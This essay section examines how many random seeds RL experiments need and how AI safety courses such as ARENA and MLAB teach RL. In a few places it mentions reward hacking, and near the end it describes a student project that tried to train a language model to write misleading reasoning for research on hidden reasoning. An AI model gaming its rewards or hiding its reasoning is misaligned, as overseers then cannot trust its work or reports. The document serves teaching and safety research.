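Achiam tells researchers to use at least three random seeds for everything, and ten or more if they want to be thorough. He supports this with a figure from Islam and Henderson's paper, in which two groups of runs that differed only in their seeds produced clearly different learning curves.

Henderson's group reported the same experiment with a statistical test. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Someone who didn't know that both groups used the same algorithm would have concluded that one was better. This was one of 126 possible splits, so the experiment shows that five seeds can mislead but not how often they do. According to *How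 Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson's group reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

A simple calculation shows what more seeds buy. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that one method beats another by 1,000 on average. With n seeds for each method, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how far it would typically move if the researcher repeated everything, is

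standard error = 1,000 × √(2/n)

With 3 seeds each, the standard error of the difference is about 816, so the gap of 1,000 is only 1.2 standard errors. With 10 seeds each, the standard error falls to about 447 and the gap is 2.2 standard errors. To be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test, the gap would have to be about 2,270 with 3 seeds and 940 with 10. Even with 10 seeds, a true difference of 1,000 would be significant only slightly more than half the time.

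The number of seeds a researcher needs therefore depends on the algorithm and the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Henderson's group estimated TRPO's average return at 2,965, with a 95% interval from 2,854 to 3,076. DDPG's average was 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370. A few seeds are enough to show that TRPO did better there, but not to measure a 10% improvement to DDPG.

Agarwal and colleagues studied the effect of small samples on a much larger scale. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. Agarwal's team trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the results would have changed. A reliable median score across games required 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed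 were enough.

The median was part of the problem because it depends on only one or two games in the middle of the ranking. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because it needs far fewer runs. It drops the top and bottom quarter of all scores and averages the rest. They also recommend reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number. Their method for computing that range worked well with 10 runs, but with 3 the ranges were too narrow.

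However, the interquartile mean can hide failures because it drops the worst quarter of runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes rare but catastrophic DQN runs in almost every environment tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away, and in a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off it immediately. Researchers should therefore report the worst runs as well.

This evidence doesn't support three seeds as a general minimum. Three can confirm a very large difference or show that a result doesn't repeat. Rahtz reran a successful experiment three times, and it succeeded only once. For the modest gains that a newcomer is likely to find, Achiam's "10 or more" is a much better starting point, though sometimes even that is too few. In 2018, Rahtz estimated that training an agent to play Pong cost about $5 per run, so ten seeds for each of two methods would have cost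 about $100.

Researchers now use RL to train language models, where each run can cost far more, and three seeds are still common. Results from some of this training vary much less between seeds than HalfCheetah results do. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 percentage points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. If those figures are right, three seeds can confirm a gain of 3 points. But three runs give a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

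Smaller gains remain doubtful. *QLPO* (2026) compares a new method for shortening a model's answers with a standard one over three seeds. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 69.0% against 68.7%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference could easily be chance. The answers were 27% shorter, which is much harder to explain by luck. *SD-Search* (2026) uses five seeds and still calls this "a modest sample" for RL.

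*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. Three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed more from each other than they did after any change to the data or training recipe. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, a researcher using the standard formula would need about 16 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gain at the 5% significance level, 44 for a 3-point gain and nearly 100 for a 2-point gain.

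Language models add another source of noise, because the same trained model can give different answers each time it takes a test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each, without retraining them, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was greatest on small tests such as AIME 2024, a mathematics exam with 30 questions, where one more right answer adds about 3 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about RL on small budgets, mentions a test whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. Researchers can reduce this noise with fairly little compute by testing the same model many times, but they have to retrain it to find out how much the results depend on the training seed.

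## How AI safety courses and self-taught learners have used the advice

OpenAI was the first organisation to teach with Spinning Up. It built the package into the 2019 curriculum for its Scholars and Fellows, the trainees whose progress had inspired the package. The essay was included, but OpenAI did not give it a separate role in the announcement.

### The 2019 workshop

On 2 February 2019, OpenAI held a one-day workshop based on the package at its San Francisco office. OpenAI reported that more than 500 people applied, about 90 attended and nearly 300 followed the livestream. Some participants had almost no experience of machine learning, while at least one had built a bot for the video game Dota.

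The day began with three hours of talks. Achiam introduced RL and its main types of algorithms, and Matthias Plappert described how OpenAI had trained a robot hand in simulation. Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team, explained how easily a badly specified reward can lead an agent to do something its designers didn't want. In the afternoon, participants worked on their own projects with help from volunteers or joined smaller sessions. Daniel Ziegler led one group through writing DQN step by step, and Achiam took questions about doing RL research, the subject of the essay.

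Participants liked the one-to-one help, but many weren't sure what to work on or didn't have time to get far. OpenAI concluded that one day was too short and that beginners needed "shovel-ready" projects they could start at once. The essay leaves readers with a similar problem, because Achiam describes three kinds of project but expects readers to find their own.

OpenAI also wrote that sharing a curriculum with many people is fairly easy, but that it wasn't obvious how to give them all mentors. It hoped workshops might help and was planning a second one with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

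### Reading lists and people studying alone

Gabriel Mukobi wrote *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* for people who want to teach themselves the skills for an engineering job in AI safety. The guide has seven levels, and Mukobi estimates that each will take at least 100 to 200 hours. Level 4 lists six RL resources, roughly in order of quality, with Spinning Up first. At Level 6, learners reimplement the main results of at least five papers, and the only entry under RL is Spinning Up's list of key papers. However, learners can choose to specialise in language or computer vision instead of RL.

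Mukobi therefore recommends the package and its reading list, but not the essay specifically. The four pieces of research advice at Level 7 include one by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, but none by Achiam. Mukobi does list Rahtz's account of reproducing a paper and Olsson's careers guide for 80,000 Hours, both of which Achiam also recommends.

People in AI safety were already recommending reimplementation when the essay came out. In *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, Jun Shern Chan describes hearing about it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where guests suggested reimplementing papers to test whether a research career would suit you. Chan used the Spinning Up package but got the idea of learning this way from the podcast. One guest, Ziegler, had spent six weeks full-time reading and implementing key deep RL papers and then got a job at OpenAI. OpenAI thanked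 Ziegler for contributing to the launch of Spinning Up, so those six weeks probably came before the essay.

Another learner started the package in 2020 for much the same reason OpenAI had given. The learner's blog post, *Spinning Up in Deep RL: Getting Started*, argues that deep RL might scale up to very capable AI, so studying today's RL systems is one way to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. The learner had studied machine learning but had never used modern RL algorithms, which is roughly the background Achiam assumes.

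Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, also runs a deep RL course. The course's optional *Additional Readings* include Spinning Up's page on PPO.

Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum, another self-study course, covers RL as its sixth topic. The learner who wrote *DLC T6 RL* spent about 40 hours on it. They spent the first 15 on exercises from ARENA, a bootcamp described below, and the other 25 on Hilton's own exercise. For help writing and debugging the code, they used *The 37 Implementation Details* and a post called *Debugging RL, Without the Agonizing Pain*. Both are newer than Achiam's essay and cover some of the same topics in more detail.

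### MLAB

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, ran its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January and August 2022. The first run had 28 participants. They programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had daily lectures and reading.

MLAB participants wrote many small programs instead of trying to replicate whole papers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research believed that people learn much faster this way because they find out sooner whether their code works. Achiam had a similar reason for telling learners to begin with tests that take less than five minutes. But Shlegeris presented this as his own belief, and Redwood may well have reached the method independently. MLAB also gave less attention to reading papers, which Achiam considers essential.

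Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run. It isn't clear how much the training contributed to these hires, since Redwood had selected these people from a large pool of applicants and then had weeks to get to know them. Redwood later said it had no plans for a third run.

### What ARENA took from Spinning Up

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that has run eight times. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) write in *ARENA 2.0* that they based the curriculum on Hilton's course, MLAB and feedback from the first ARENA. The second run lasted six weeks and included seven days on RL, which began with basic theory and continued through DQN and PPO to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers.

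ARENA also drew directly on Spinning Up. Quarel (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun*, the slides for an ARENA lecture, lists "OpenAI Intro to Policy Optimisation" as a reference and links to the third chapter of the package's introduction. The slides also prove the "Expected Grad-Log-Prob Lemma", which has the same name in OpenAI's table of contents. The lemma says that if an agent chooses its actions from the policy π, then on average

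E[ ∇ log π(a | s) ] = 0

In the two-action example with θ = 0, the policy picks each action half the time, and the derivative of log π is 0.5 for one action and −0.5 for the other. The average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. If the policy picks the first action with probability 0.75, the derivatives become 0.25 and −0.75, and the average is still 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.75) = 0.

A program can subtract any number from the return without changing the average gradient, as long as the number doesn't depend on the action. This is why A2C and PPO can subtract the value function's prediction.

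Quarel cites a tutorial from the package, not the essay. ARENA's learners write algorithms themselves and test them on CartPole, much as Achiam recommends, but ARENA seems to have taken this approach mainly from MLAB and Hilton.

The slides include one exercise that Achiam doesn't have. In "SpinnyPole", the agent has to spin the pole as fast as it can without running off the track, and Quarel leaves the reward as a row of question marks. Anyone who fills it in faces the problem that Amodei described at the OpenAI workshop. For example, an agent rewarded only for speed might spin the pole very fast but run off the track.

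### What ARENA's participants reported

Participants in ARENA 2.0 gave their lowest ratings to RL and to a chapter on training large models. They gave the structure of the RL material a median score of 6 out of 10, compared with 9 for the chapter on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. McDougall and O'Rourke thought this was largely because fewer people had tested the later chapters beforehand.

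ARENA participants who had hoped to learn RLHF also wanted to build more of it themselves, because they felt the ready-made libraries they used hid details they needed to understand. OpenAI had made almost the same complaint about RL libraries in 2018. The organisers decided to have future participants write more of the RLHF and large-scale training code from scratch, but ARENA didn't test whether people who wrote more code understood RLHF better.

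ARENA now spends one week on RL, after an optional week on neural networks and a week on transformers. It then spends a week on evaluating language models and a week on projects. Participants rate their own skills out of 10 at the start and end of the programme. The table gives their average RL ratings from ARENA's reports on its fifth to eighth runs.

| Run | Participants | RL before | RL after |
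|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

In the most recent run, participants' confidence that they could build a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6, and a DQN agent from 3.3 to 7.9. They felt much surer of their ability to write a particular algorithm than of their grasp of RL in general. Rahtz had a similar experience after reimplementing a paper.

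Participants' confidence rose by a fairly consistent three points or so in each run, but confidence can rise faster than skill. ARENA selected about 35 people from some 570 applicants for its eighth run, and it had no comparison group. Participants also had lectures, expert teaching assistants and a partner to program with, so their ratings can't show how much they learned from writing the algorithms.

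The help seems to have mattered a lot. Participants in the eighth run guessed that they would have needed 3.3 weeks to reach the same level in RL on their own, instead of one, the highest estimate for any week of the course. One told ARENA that the main benefit wasn't faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", which someone following the essay at home has to find elsewhere.

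The job figures are even weaker evidence about the teaching. At the end of the eighth run, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others had entered hiring processes because they attended.

### Small games and work on language models

In the essay's exercises, learners train programs to balance poles and control simulated robots, whereas most of ARENA now concerns language models. Although a learner with a few months to spare could reasonably skip the games, the same algorithms can train a language model, because writing text one word at a time is also a sequence of actions and the result can be scored.

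An unsigned study guide to ARENA's exercises, arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, sets out the correspondence:

| | CartPole | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Four numbers | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | Push left or right | Choose the next token (a word or part of a word) |
| Episode | One attempt to balance the pole | One complete answer |
| Reward | 1 at every step | A score for the whole answer |

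The model therefore has thousands of possible actions instead of two, and it has to work out which of them earned a score that arrives only at the end. It also starts with abilities that training can damage. In one exercise, learners reward a model for the number of full stops it writes, and without some restraint it could learn to produce punctuation instead of useful text. RLHF programs therefore charge the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In a common version, the reward for each token becomes

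adjusted reward = reward − β · log( π(token) / π₀(token) )

Here π₀ is the original model and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a full stop earns 1 point, and training has raised its probability from 0.05 under the original model to 0.5. The log of the ratio is about 2.3. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, so writing the full stop still gives a net gain. With β = 0.5 the penalty is 1.15, which is more than the full stop earns.

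Someone who has written PPO for CartPole already knows most of this program, including the policy, the value function, the probability ratio and the clipping. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* that his course on training language models covers REINFORCE (another name for VPG), then PPO and GRPO, before turning to code. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question instead of training a value function. VPG, the simplest algorithm on Achiam's list, is thus still a starting point for current methods.

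In 2026, ARENA added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to its RL week. Developers use this method to train models to reason, rewarding a model when a program confirms that its answer is right, for instance in mathematics. ARENA still teaches DQN and PPO alongside it. *Unit 3* from BlueDot Impact, which also teaches AI safety, moves from DQN and PPO to RLHF.

Debugging habits transfer as well. The 12-week guide requires learners to pass five "probes" before they train PPO on CartPole. A probe is an environment so simple that the programmer knows what the agent should learn. For example, if every episode lasts one step and earns 1 point, the value function should soon predict 1. If it doesn't, the programmer knows where to look for the bug. This extends Achiam's advice to start with simple environments. The same approach should be at least as useful for language models, where a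 failed run can cost far more.

Experience with small games may not be enough, though. In *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*, Baroni and Baker (2025) describe their five-day final project for the course, in which they used RL to train a language model with 4 billion parameters. They wanted it to solve school mathematics problems while writing out reasoning that would lead other models to the wrong answer, so that researchers could study how a model might hide its reasoning. They didn't succeed, and blamed their inexperience with RL, rewards that came too rarely, and a lot of reward hacking, in which the model scored well without doing what they wanted. Rare rewards and reward hacking are familiar RL problems, so more practice with RL would probably have helped. But CartPole gives a reward at every step, so it offers little practice with rare rewards.

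Some algorithms on Achiam's list are less useful for this work than others. DDPG is for continuous actions, while a language model chooses from a fixed set of tokens, and ARENA's 2026 list of RL topics omits it. The 12-week guide tells learners to skip ARENA's exercises on Atari games and simulated robots and go straight from CartPole to RLHF. DQN is harder to judge because it teaches value functions well, but the methods in Lambert's course train a policy directly.

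Limited time is another reason to be selective. ARENA has only five days for RL, and several participants in the eighth run already found the RL lectures rushed. When ARENA asked what else to teach, the most common requests were for programming with AI agents, attacking models to find their weaknesses, supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check, and limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do. RL was still the second most popular part of the course, and 8 of the 26 participants chose it as their favourite.

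Employers may care more about the general skill of implementing papers than about deep RL. Mukobi spoke to researchers and engineers at seven organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood, and all said that being able to implement a recent paper efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate. Even before ChatGPT, Mukobi gave transformers a level of their own and made RL optional. ARENA's graduates have since gone to Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which all test advanced AI models. Knowing DDPG is little help in designing and running evaluations, which make up much of that work.

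A newcomer to safety work would probably do best to implement VPG and PPO, test them on CartPole and then apply PPO to a small language model. DDPG and Atari games are useful mainly to people who want to work on robotics or RL itself.

The essay's advice on experiments has stayed more useful than its list of algorithms. In ARENA's week on evaluating language models, some participants wanted more guidance on what makes a good evaluation, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Achiam covers fair comparisons and repeated runs in the last main part of the essay, and researchers need them as much when comparing two language models as when comparing two versions of PPO.
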